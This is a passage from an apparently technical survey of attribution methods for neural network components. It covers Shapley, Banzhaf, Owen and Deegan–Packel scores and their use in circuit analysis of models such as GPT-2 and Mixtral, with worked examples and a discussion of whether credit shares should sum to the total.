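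The scores add up to the total because the contributions in every order do. The first part to switch on contributes v(first) − v(none), the second contributes v(first two) − v(first), and so on until the last part brings the output to v(all). In the sum, each intermediate output appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only v(all) − v(none) remains. Since every order gives this total, the average over orders does too. The same argument works for any weighted average of orders, so completeness alone does not justify giving all orders equal weight.

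In the five-part example, A comes before B in half of the 120 orders and after B in the other half. The same is true of C and D.

| Part | Contribution before its partner | Contribution after its partner | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 2 | 3.25 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| E (no partner) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 9.5 | 10.5 | 10 |

The two middle columns are the restoration and removal effects, and in this example the Shapley value is their plain average.

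### Four axioms and one solution

The usual argument for equal weights is that only the Shapley value satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all) − v(none).
- Symmetry: two parts that contribute equally to every set of the other parts get equal scores.
- Null player: a part that never changes the output scores zero.
- Additivity: if an analyst adds two measured outputs together, each part's score for the sum is the sum of its two separate scores.

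Interaction terms give a short proof that the scores are unique. Any value function is v(none) plus a sum of simpler outputs, one for each non-empty set T of parts. The output for T equals d(T) when every part in T is active and 0 otherwise. Parts outside T never change this output, so they score zero. Parts in T are interchangeable, so they score the same, and since their scores must add up to d(T), each gets d(T) divided by the number of parts in T. By additivity, a part's score for the whole function is the sum of these shares, which is the Shapley value's equal division of joint terms.

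To rely on this proof, an auditor must accept the axioms for artificial outputs that no network computes. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms need to hold only for the game itself, its subgames, and sums and differences of these. For a network, a subgame is the same model with some components permanently absent. An auditor who finds additivity hard to justify can also replace it and the null player axiom with the single condition that a component's score depends only on its marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this condition leads to the same formula.

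Additivity lets an analyst combine scores from separate calculations. The scores for the logit of "Mary" minus the scores for the logit of "John" are the scores for the logit difference, and averaging the scores from many prompts gives the scores for the average output. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) gives the example of hospitals that cannot share their test data but can each compute scores and then combine them. The axiom does not cover nonlinear changes of scale, so an analyst cannot convert scores for logits into scores for probabilities.

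### Owen's extension and the straight path

The Shapley value is also a path score, but on a different function from the one that integrated gradients usually follows. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extends a value function from on/off switches to every setting in between. One way to read a setting xᵢ is as the probability that part i is active, independently of the others. The extension f is then the expected output:

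f(x) = sum over all sets S of (product of xⱼ for j in S) × (product of 1 − xⱼ for j outside S) × v(S)

Owen proved that integrating the gradient of f along the straight path where every setting equals t, from t = 0 to t = 1, gives the Shapley value. To see why, suppose each part switches on at a random moment between 0 and 1, which makes all orders equally likely. If part i switches on at moment t, each other part is already on with probability t. The gradient of f with respect to xᵢ, taken where every setting equals t, is i's expected contribution when it switches on at that moment, so averaging it over t averages i's contribution over all orders.

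For A and B, the extension is 4.5a + 3b − 2.5ab. A's gradient along the path is 4.5 − 2.5t, which averages 3.25. The straight path through the model gave A 3. The model's function is 5 × min(1, 0.9a + 0.6b), so A's gradient stays at 4.5 until the output reaches the ceiling, then drops to zero. The two functions are equal when each switch is fully on or off but differ in between. With both switches at one half, the model outputs 3.75, while the extension gives 3.125, the average of the four equally likely outputs 0, 4.5, 3 and 5.

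C and D each score 1.5 by either method because their product, 3cd, is linear in each switch. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) notes that the path-based and Shapley divisions coincide for every multilinear function.

For other functions, the choice depends on whether an analyst treats components as either present or absent, which suits the Shapley value, or as varying in strength, which suits integrated gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* identifies integrated gradients with the Aumann–Shapley value, which economists use to divide costs among quantities that vary continuously. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) describes how Shapley values converge to the Aumann–Shapley value as an analyst splits the players into ever finer pieces. Cutting A and B into more and thinner slices would therefore move their totals from 3.25 and 1.75 toward 3 and 2.

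### Estimating the average

The exact formula requires the output for all 2ⁿ sets of parts, so analysts estimate the Shapley value from a random sample of orders. In each order, they switch the parts on one at a time and record how much each part changes the output. They then average each part's changes across the orders. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, one order takes 144 ablated runs and yields one contribution per head. A thousand orders take 144,000 runs, compared with 144 for removal effects.

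The typical error in a score is the standard deviation of the part's contributions divided by the square root of the number of orders. A's contribution is 4.5 or 2 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 1.25. The typical error is 0.125 with 100 orders and half that with 400. E's contribution is always 2, so one order is enough.

This error does not show up in the total. A single order gives a list such as 4.5, 0.5, 0, 3 and 2, which sums to exactly 10 even though four of the five scores are wrong. An analyst using integrated gradients can tell from a wrong sum that more steps are needed. Scores from sampled orders have the right sum however few orders are sampled, so an auditor should ask for the standard errors instead.

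Owen's integral gives another way to estimate Shapley values by sampling. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) treats a part's score as its expected contribution when every other part is active with probability q, averaged over q. An analyst can choose values of q, draw random sets at each one, and average the measured contributions. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) report in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the original version, which uses evenly spaced values of q, is biased, and that later versions correct this.

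### Removing the highest-scoring neurons

Ghorbani and Zou were the first to apply the Shapley value to the neurons of a large network. They scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, by their contributions to accuracy, and removed a filter by replacing its output with its mean. To reduce computation, they removed filters one by one from the full network in each order and stopped once performance fell below a threshold, counting all later contributions as zero. They also stopped sampling filters that were clearly inside or outside the top 100. On a smaller network, this second step cut the samples for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000 and barely changed the ranking.

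Removing the 10 highest-scoring filters lowered the classifier's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. When filters were ranked by conductance, it took twice as many removals to bring accuracy down to chance.

They also used negative scores to repair a model. A network that identified gender from photographs was right for only 54.7% of Black women. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised this to 81.9%, and average accuracy across four groups rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Removing filters chosen by conductance raised the average only to 88.7%, after 105 removals.

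These experiments show that the ranking picks out filters that matter a lot as a group. They do not test whether a filter with twice the score deserves twice the credit. Stopping early also breaks completeness, because the scores leave out whatever the remaining filters still produce. Some of the interactions that the scores divide may also come from using accuracy as the measured output, and not from the network.

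### Heads, experts and the parts of a head

Later studies examined language models. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, scored all 144 heads in each of two models, BERT and RoBERTa, on 67 grammatical constructions. The measured output was a classifier's accuracy at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. They grouped constructions whose heads had similar scores, and six of the ten groups largely matched between the models. They then removed the ten highest-scoring heads for one construction and tested the other constructions. In BERT, for three of the six matching groups, this reduced accuracy significantly more on constructions in the same group than on those outside it.

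Their scores are less precise than a list of percentages would suggest. They stopped sampling a head once they were 90% confident that its score was positive or negative, using this limit on the error:

error ≤ σ × √(2 log(3/δ) ÷ m) + 3R × log(3/δ) ÷ m

Here σ is the observed standard deviation, m the number of samples, R the range of possible contributions (set to 1) and δ the chance that the limit fails (set to 0.1). With these settings the second term is about 10.2 ÷ m, so a head that adds one percentage point of accuracy needs more than 1,000 samples before the sign of its contribution is clear, even if that contribution never varies. The rule finds helpful heads efficiently, but it was not designed to measure how much each one helps.

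In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose 32 layers each have eight alternative MLP blocks, called experts. They sampled 1,000 orders of the 256 experts, which took just under nine days on one GPU. The intact model answered about 65% of a set of school math problems correctly. Removing the 70 experts that scored lowest on arithmetic reduced this accuracy by 14%, and removing one high-scoring expert reduced it by about as much. Removing the 40 highest-scoring experts reduced it to zero.

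Exact values are practical when there are few players. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, divide a single head's contribution among its query, key and value. Each of the three uses activations from either the clean or the corrupted prompt, so the analyst needs only eight combinations per head:

query score = ⅓[v(Q) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(QK) − v(K)] + ⅙[v(QV) − v(V)] + ⅓[v(QKV) − v(KV)]

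The output here is how far the head's result points in the direction that separates the two answers. The three scores add up to the head's own contribution. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the query dominated in heads that copy the name, and the key dominated in the heads that steer them. Unpack always splits a head's credit equally among the three inputs, so these results suggest that this equal split misses differences between heads. However, the measurements cover only the last position in the prompt.

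### Equal scores for opposite relationships

Suppose two identical parts together produce 3 units. Each part has a Shapley value of 1.5 regardless of how the two interact, although the effect of editing one part depends heavily on that interaction.

| Relationship | Shapley value of each part | Fall after removing one | Fall after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
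| Each part adds 1.5 by itself | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Both parts are necessary | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |

Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual scores cannot show whether two neurons overlap or depend on each other, and recommend analyzing pairs as well. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) studies whole models that work side by side, and proves that a model can have a positive Shapley value even if a fixed mixture of the others reproduces its behavior exactly. A positive score is therefore not evidence that a system needs the unit that received it.

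Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, respond by replacing the average contribution with the smallest contribution across all orders. In their example, X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the outcome, with some noise at each step. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, even though X1 and X2 add no information about the outcome once X3 is known. The minimums are 0, 0 and 1, which correctly mark X1 and X2 as redundant. Because the minimums test for redundancy rather than divide the total into shares, they need not add up to it.

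The test assumes null monotonicity, which means that a part that adds nothing to some set adds nothing to any larger set. Mutual dependence violates this assumption. In the five-part example, the minimum contributions are 2, 0.5, 0, 0 and 2, so MinShap would classify C and D as redundant even though removing either one lowers the output by 3 units. Zheng and Raskutti suggest applying the method to attention heads, learned features and circuits, but they warn that strong redundancy, nonlinear interactions and changes in the network after ablation could violate the assumption.

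When the assumption does hold, a part's minimum is zero exactly when its removal effect is zero, so MinShap identifies the same parts as removing each one from the intact model. MinShap is more stable than removing one part at a time when an analyst has to estimate contributions from noisy data. In one simulation with 20 input variables, repeated runs of MinShap selected sets with an average overlap of 0.98, compared with 0.71 for leaving out one variable at a time. An auditor who can ablate a component and measure the result precisely benefits less from MinShap. Like removal effects, MinShap gives both parts of an OR machine a score of zero.

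### Splitting, duplicating and grouping

Shapley scores depend on how an analyst divides the model, so D's score can change even when the model and D's role in it stay the same. Suppose C consists of two pieces that are both necessary. If the analyst lists them separately, all three parts are necessary and each gets 1 of the 3 units. C's total rises from 1.5 to 2, and D's score falls from 1.5 to 1. If C were divided into five such pieces, D would get only 0.5.

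Splitting can also lower a component's total. If A consists of two equal pieces that each supply 0.45 to the component with the ceiling, the pieces together score 2.92 instead of 3.25, and B rises from 1.75 to 2.08. Adding an exact copy of B to an OR machine reduces A's share from a half to a third, because three parts can now each produce the output. An auditor who lists an MLP block neuron by neuron but each head as a single part may therefore shift credit between the block and the heads.

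Grouping the parts offers some protection. The Owen value is a version of the Shapley value for players that belong to groups. It uses only the orders in which all members of a group switch on one after another. If the two pieces of C form a group, D either precedes both or follows both, so it gets 1.5 again and the pieces get 0.75 each. Grouping the two pieces of A likewise restores B's 1.75. The contributions in every order still add up to the full output, so the scores remain complete. Liu and colleagues caution readers not to confuse the Owen value with Owen's multilinear extension. Owen and Winter (1992) adapt Owen's integral to calculate the Owen value in *The multilinear extension and the coalition structure value*.

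Groups can also make an exact calculation possible. The 26 heads of the name circuit form seven groups, which have only 128 combinations. However, the protection depends on the choice of groups. An analyst who puts D in the same group as one piece of C will get different scores, so a report should state the groups and the reason for choosing them.

### Orders that follow the computation

The Shapley value ignores the direction in which information flows. In the earlier example, one component writes 1 unit and a later backup supplies 0.7 only if the first is missing. Their Shapley values are 0.65 and 0.35, so the backup gets more than a third of the credit for an output to which it added nothing in the normal run.

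An analyst can instead average only over orders in which earlier components switch on before the later ones that read from them. The first component then gets the whole unit and the backup gets zero, which matches the usual judgment that the cause that acts first is responsible. The scores still add up to the total, but they no longer satisfy symmetry.

This restriction gives an unintuitive result for chains. If D only passes on what C computes, C switches on first and adds nothing, because D is not yet on to carry its result to the output. D then gets all 3 units. Reversing the rule would give C all 3, but it would also give the backup 0.7 and the first component only 0.3. Neither direction gives the intuitive answer in both cases, so justifying the direction of an order-restricted score requires more than knowing the order of the layers.

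### Combinations that the network never enters

A score based on all orders includes many states with most of the network missing. In a random order of 144 heads, the number of other heads already active is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 143. Half the weight in a head's score therefore falls on states with at most 71 of the others active. Ghorbani and Zou found that performance falls to almost nothing in such states, so they could skip them. Fekete and Bjerva likewise stopped sampling once fewer than half the heads remained. They acknowledge that setting heads to zero puts a model in unfamiliar states, where it is hard to separate a head's importance from the damage done by the zeros.

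Like restoration effects, Shapley values should therefore depend more on the choice of absent state than removal effects do. Skipping the most damaged states avoids part of the problem, but the scores then no longer add up exactly to the total effect. Another option is to score only the components under investigation and let everything else run normally. If the players are the 26 heads of the name circuit, the other 118 heads stay active in every combination, and the scores still add up to the whole effect of switching the circuit on.

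### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value averages a part's contributions over all sets of the other parts, weighting each set equally, rather than each order as the Shapley value does. Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, shows that this value equals the gradient of the multilinear extension at the midpoint, where each part is active with probability one half. The Banzhaf value belongs to a family called semivalues, which keep the other main properties of the Shapley value but drop efficiency.

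Banzhaf values can fail to add up to the total because of how they count interaction terms. A part is credited with d(T) only when the other k − 1 members of T are active, which happens in one of every 2ᵏ⁻¹ sets. Together, the k members are therefore credited with k ÷ 2ᵏ⁻¹ times the term, which is 1 times for a pair, 0.75 for a trio and 0.5 for a group of four. The Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same in the five-part example because all its interactions are between pairs, but they differ once three parts interact.

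| Machine with three parts, output 1 when all are on | Shapley values | Banzhaf values | Banzhaf sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts are necessary | ⅓ each | ¼ each | ¾ |
| Any one part is enough | ⅓ each | ¼ each | ¾ |
| Output is 1 if an odd number are on | ⅓ each | 0 each | 0 |

In the odd-number machine, each part raises the output in half of the combinations and lowers it in the other half, so the Banzhaf values are all zero even though the parts together produce the entire output. Rescaling the scores to match the total would hide the shortfall in the first two machines and is impossible in the third.

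The Banzhaf value also gives most of its weight to a narrow range of states. For a head in GPT-2 small, about 95% of the sets of the other 143 heads contain between 60 and 83 heads, so the intact model has almost no influence on the score. The main advantage of the Banzhaf value is that the same random sample of ablations can be used to score every component. The analyst subtracts the average output without a component from the average output with it, which is closely related to fitting a regression to random ablations.

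Completeness may matter little to someone who only wants a ranking. Liu and colleagues removed the input features that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how far its performance fell. Removing the features ranked highest by exact Shapley values caused the largest fall in only one of the four settings where they could compute those values. Their own method estimates a semivalue that puts extra weight on the smallest and largest sets. It needs fewer evaluations, but its scores generally do not sum to the exact total. It still returns the exact Shapley values when the parts' contributions simply add.

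## Components that belong to more than one circuit

Shapley and Banzhaf values use the output of every combination of components. Many audits start with much less. For example, two separate searches may each return a different circuit that reproduces the behavior. If the circuits share a component, the auditor has to decide how much credit that component should get.

### Several circuits for one behavior

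In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could test every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers without error. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

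These counts include circuits with unnecessary parts, so they are a poor measure of how many meaningfully different circuits exist. The number of valid explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute up to four logic gates at once, which suggests that networks computing more functions have fewer valid explanations. The number rose steeply with network size, however. The researchers point out that several explanations may be acceptable to someone who only needs to predict or control the behavior.

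In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 on the name task. Their search penalized connections that belonged to an earlier circuit. It produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. The two circuits shared 96 connections, about twice as many as two random sets of the same sizes would share.

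Twenty such searches produced circuits that averaged 99.6% accuracy, with only 11 connections shared by all. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core. However, those 11 connections alone gave over 90% accuracy, and twenty random sets of connections the size of these circuits would almost certainly have nothing in common. The circuits therefore seem to share a small but important part. Chen, Jin and colleagues also argue that the alternative circuits are active in normal operation, unlike backup heads. Running a circuit by itself shows only that it can produce the answer, not how much it contributes in the intact model.

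Arbitrary details of a search can also change the circuit. When the same researchers varied only the order in which a greedy search visited the heads within each layer, the circuits averaged 353 connections, and 174 connections appeared in every run. A method that learns which connections to keep produced more consistent circuits when it had to match the model's probabilities for every word. Its least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34%, compared with 6% when it only had to get the name right.

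A stricter test may shorten the list of valid circuits. Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared circuits with GPT-2 small on the name task. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. An auditor who also required a circuit to reproduce the model's errors might reject all of these circuits.

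Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that the rule for breaking ties between heads can change the measured overlap. They compared two separately trained versions of a model that predicts steps in formal proofs. The overlap between the versions' ten top-scoring heads was 0.666 when the software broke ties by the heads' numbering, and 0.028 when it broke them at random. Although they compared two models rather than circuits within one model, a head may likewise appear in several circuits only because the software lists it first. Sheng and Fu recommend reporting the tie-breaking rule and the overlap expected by chance.

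Two different circuits may also be two versions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes 75 circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models, extracted using words that ranged from rare to common. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found only with words of one frequency also helped with words of other frequencies. In the four larger models, the connections shared across most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with words of the same frequency also gave different circuits. Any score based on how many circuits contain a component will therefore be higher for components that appear in many near-copies.

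### Minimal sufficient sets

Before counting circuits, an auditor should remove the unnecessary components from each one. A set of components is sufficient if it produces the behavior when all other components are absent. It is a minimal sufficient set if no smaller set within it is sufficient. Game theorists call such a set a minimal winning coalition.

A circuit may not be minimal even if removing any single part breaks it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a circuit of three parts, two of which cancel out. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, but removing the canceling pair leaves it working. This cannot happen if the behavior is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a working set never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that a greedy search then always ends at a minimal sufficient set. Real networks can violate monotonicity because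 some components push the output away from the correct answer.

The absent state also affects which sets are sufficient. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Julie gives Bob a lethal dose of poison and Jane gives him half of one. If Julie's alternative was to give nothing, her dose is the only minimal sufficient set. If her alternative was to give half a dose, Jane's half would have made the total lethal, so Jane's dose is a minimal sufficient set too. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on Julie's options. In a network, the absent state corresponds to Julie's alternative, so a component can belong to a minimal sufficient set under mean ablation but not under zero ablation.

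### Adding up credit circuit by circuit

Suppose the output is 1 if C and at least one of A and B are active, and 0 otherwise. C could be a head that writes a name, and A and B could be two heads that can each pass it the information about which name to write. The minimal sufficient sets are {A, C} and {B, C}.

An auditor who studies {A, C} alone concludes that the output is A AND C, and gives each component a score of 1/2. The same analysis of {B, C} gives B and C 1/2 each. Adding the two sets of scores gives C a total of 1, and A and B 1/2 each. These totals sum to 2, although the output is 1.

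The extra unit appears because the auditor left out a negative interaction term. The terms are +1 for {A, C}, +1 for {B, C} and −1 for {A, B, C}, and the auditor counted only the first two. The third is negative because two working circuits produce no more output than one.

This double counting occurs because each circuit can account for the whole output, whether or not the circuits share a component. Two separate circuits, {A, C} and {B, D}, would also receive 2 units of credit in total. When the circuits share C, C receives credit from both.

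The table compares this sum with scores from other methods.

| Score | C | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares added circuit by circuit | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Removal effect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Restoration effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Deegan–Packel index | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Holler index, scaled to sum to 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
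| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

The removal effects sum to 1, so they pass the completeness check, but they don't show that C works only with A or B. The restoration effects are all zero because no part works alone. For the Shapley value, C completes a working set whenever it comes second or third, which happens in four of the six orders, while A completes one only in the order C, A, B. For the Banzhaf value, adding C turns three of the four sets of other parts into working sets, and adding A does so for one of four.

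### Scores based on the list of circuits

The Deegan–Packel index divides the output equally among the minimal sufficient sets, and then divides each set's share equally among its members:

score of i = (1 ÷ number of sets) × sum of (1 ÷ size of set) over all sets that contain i

In the example, each of the two circuits gets half a unit of credit, or a quarter for each of its two members. C belongs to both circuits, so it gets 1/2. The scores always sum to 1. A component's score is the average credit it would get if an auditor picked one minimal circuit at random and split the credit equally among its members.

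The Holler index, also called the Holler–Packel index, counts the circuits, or minimal sufficient sets, that contain a component. Here the counts are 2 for C and 1 each for A and B. They total 4, so the auditor has to divide each by 4 to make them sum to 1.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an outcome is to depending on a single cause:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

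Here k is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome depends on that cause. If the outcome already depends on the cause, as it does on C in the example, k is 0 and the cause's responsibility is 1. The output depends on A only after the auditor removes B, so k is 1 and A's responsibility is 1/2. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1. The scores are not shares of a total, so they need not sum to 1.

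This definition can also distinguish an active cause from a dormant backup. When Suzy's rock arrives first, her responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0, provided the causal model records whose rock hit first. If the model records only who threw, each of them gets 1/2. Similarly, a list of sufficient sets doesn't distinguish an active component from its backup.

The indices differ more when the circuits have different sizes. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) applies the indices to input features. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee a model's decision, whatever values the other features take. In the paper's example, a program approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants the money for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. If an applicant meets every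 condition, the approval has three explanations: age with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone.

| Score | Age | Purpose | Credit score | Bank balance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deegan–Packel index | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Holler index, scaled | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |

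The Deegan–Packel index gives more credit to features that suffice alone, while the Holler index ignores the size of each set. The responsibilities are equal because the applicant loses the loan only if all three routes to approval fail, which takes three changes whichever feature the auditor starts with.

Biradar and colleagues do not divide by the number of sets, so their Deegan–Packel scores sum to the number of explanations. For A, B and C, this reproduces the double count of 2. They also prove that no index of this kind can satisfy four conditions at once: equal treatment of features, zero for features in no explanation, a fixed total of 1, and a score that depends only on the explanations containing the feature. If {A} is the only sufficient set, A must score 1. If {B} is also sufficient, as in the OR machine, the sets containing A have not changed, so A must still score 1. B must score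 1 for the same reason, which makes the total 2 and breaks the third condition. An auditor must therefore choose between scores that sum to the output and scores that stay the same when someone discovers an unrelated circuit.

They tested the indices on classifiers built to conceal bias. In one experiment with criminal-risk data, the classifier relied on race for realistic records and on irrelevant features for artificial ones. Each of their indices ranked race first for at least 86% of the records. SHAP, a popular method that estimates Shapley values from artificial inputs, did so for 42%. This result supports using the indices for models with few inputs, where a program can list every explanation. The 2024 paper *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* reports that simple cases in which Deegan–Packel gives clearly bad results are hard to construct, although the index lacks some properties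 that the paper considers relevant.

Circuits usually meet a weaker standard than these explanations, because analysts test them with only one replacement value for each absent component. Hadad and colleagues checked circuits in small image classifiers against a continuous range of replacements. Of the circuits found with zero ablation, 38% to 58% passed, as did 33% to 63% of those found with mean ablation. When the search itself included the check, all the circuits passed and were similar in size, but each search took 3 to 90 minutes instead of less than a second.

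Auditors should also state which sets an index uses. Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021), in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, apply the same formulas to breaking sets, the minimal sets whose change flips the decision. In the example with A, B and C, these are {C} and {A, B}. Each part belongs to one of them, so the Holler index is equal for all three. The 2021 paper's responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest breaking set that contains the part. This gives Chockler and Halpern's scores of 1 for C and 1/2 each for A and B. In the 2023 paper, the responsibility index is based on sufficient sets instead and gives every part 1/2.

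### Three overlapping circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues also measured a case of shared parts in a real model. They found three connections that together reached 86.7% accuracy on the name task with everything else set to zero. The connections run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of a head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. The researchers then removed every combination of these connections from the intact model.

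| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

With the rest of the model running, any two of the three connections are enough. Each pair is therefore a minimal sufficient set, and each connection belongs to two pairs. Splitting the effect of 68.8 percentage points equally within each pair, then adding up each connection's shares, would give every connection the whole effect and make the total three times too large.

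Testing one connection at a time has the opposite problem, because it gives the connections too little credit. The three removal effects sum to 0.4 points, and the three restoration effects sum to 0.7. An auditor could run both experiments and discard all three connections as unimportant. Shapley values from the same measurements are 23.0, 22.9 and 22.9 points. The Deegan–Packel index gives each connection a third of the credit, and each has a responsibility of about 1/2.

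The scores do not show why removing a second connection does so much more damage than removing one. The connections lie one after another on a single route, so removing one should already disable it. Accuracy also falls below the 50% expected from guessing between two names, so the damaged model tends to choose the wrong name. Repeating the experiment with the logit difference instead of accuracy would show whether the sudden drop comes partly from the choice of measure.

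The circuits an auditor can find also depend on how broadly they define the behavior. When the researchers banned all three connections, their search found no good circuit for the full name task, but it did find good circuits when they split the sentences into two groups by which name came first.

### When the list is incomplete

An auditor who has found only the circuit {A, C} would give A and C a Deegan–Packel score of 1/2 each and B a score of 0. These scores sum to 1, so the auditor cannot tell from the total that a circuit is missing.

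An auditor can check for missing circuits by ablating a set of components that includes at least one member of every listed circuit. If the behavior persists, the list is missing a circuit. Here, ablating A leaves the output at 1, and a search through the remaining components finds {B, C}. Ablating C would not reveal the missing circuit, because that circuit needs C too. Components that appear in only one listed circuit are therefore better choices for this test than shared ones.

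If the behavior is monotonic, this test can even prove that a list of minimal circuits is complete. The auditor has to try every set that disables all the listed circuits and has no unnecessary members. The proof supposes that a minimal circuit M is missing:

1. No listed circuit lies entirely inside M, because M would then not be minimal.
2. The components outside M therefore include a member of every listed circuit, so they contain at least one of the auditor's test sets.
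3. Removing that test set leaves M intact, and the behavior survives.

If removing each test set destroys the behavior, no circuit is missing from the list. For the list {A, C} and {B, C}, the test sets are {C} and {A, B}, and removing either set brings the output to 0. In a related result, Hadad and colleagues prove that for monotonic behaviors, the smallest set that includes a member of every circuit is also the smallest set whose removal breaks the behavior.

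Large circuits have so many test sets that an auditor can try only a sample. The two GPT-2 circuits with 96 shared connections have about 1.27 million, nearly all of them pairs with one connection from each circuit. Finding no survivor in the sample is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the list is complete. Repeating the search with a penalty on overlap is another way to find missing circuits.

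*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This identifies stable parts, but it can discard components that substitute for each other, even when the behavior needs one of them. If half the runs return {A, C} and half return {B, C}, only C appears in most of them, and C alone produces none of the behavior. The auditor should run the retained components by themselves before calling them a circuit. Shapley values avoid this problem because calculating them doesn't require a list of circuits.

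Chockler and Halpern account for the remaining uncertainty with a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what someone knows. If ten marksmen fire and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose an auditor has confirmed {A, C} and thinks there is a 70% chance that {B, C} also works. A's responsibility is 1 if {A, C} is the only circuit and 1/2 if {B, C} also works, so its expected value is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. B's is 0.35, and C's is 1 in either case. The scores for A and B depend on the assumed 70%, so the auditor should publish that figure with them.

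## Whether shares should add up, and reporting joint effects instead

Shapley values and Deegan–Packel scores always sum to the output, while removal effects, Banzhaf values and degrees of responsibility may not. Some researchers think numbers count as shares only if they add up to a fixed total. Others think no sensible method can make the numbers add up that way once components interact, and would rather report joint effects without dividing them.

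### Why a fixed total is useful

A fixed total gives the scores a common scale. A component that receives 2 of 10 units accounts for a fifth of the output, and an auditor can compare this share with the component's share on another prompt. Removal effects have no fixed total, so if ten components are all necessary, their effects add up to ten times the output.

A complete list also leaves nothing unassigned, whereas removal effects leave the whole output of the OR machine without a source.

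Finally, if an analyst scores the whole model but publishes only the largest scores, readers can subtract their sum from the output to see how much is missing. This check fails if the analyst computes Shapley values for only a short list of components, because those scores always sum to the effect of switching on the listed components. Any component left off the list is then part of the baseline output, so an audit should publish v(none) and v(all) next to the scores.

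### What a fixed total leaves open

An analyst can make almost any set of scores complete by multiplying them all by the same number. In the five-part example, removal effects sum to 10.5 and restoration effects to 9.5, so rescaling each set slightly brings both sums to 10.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled removal effects | 1.90 | 0.48 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.90 | 10 |
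| Rescaled restoration effects | 4.74 | 3.16 | 0 | 0 | 2.11 | 10 |
| Shapley values | 3.25 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 10 |

All three lists pass the check, but C's share ranges from 0% to 29%. Requiring a correct total gives only one equation, which is not enough to determine five scores.

Defenders of completeness can reply that they never relied on it alone. They also require additivity, which rescaling violates. Rescaling removal effects separately for each of the three pieces of the formula would give A a score of 4 instead of 1.90. The dispute is therefore about whether the axioms as a group are reasonable.

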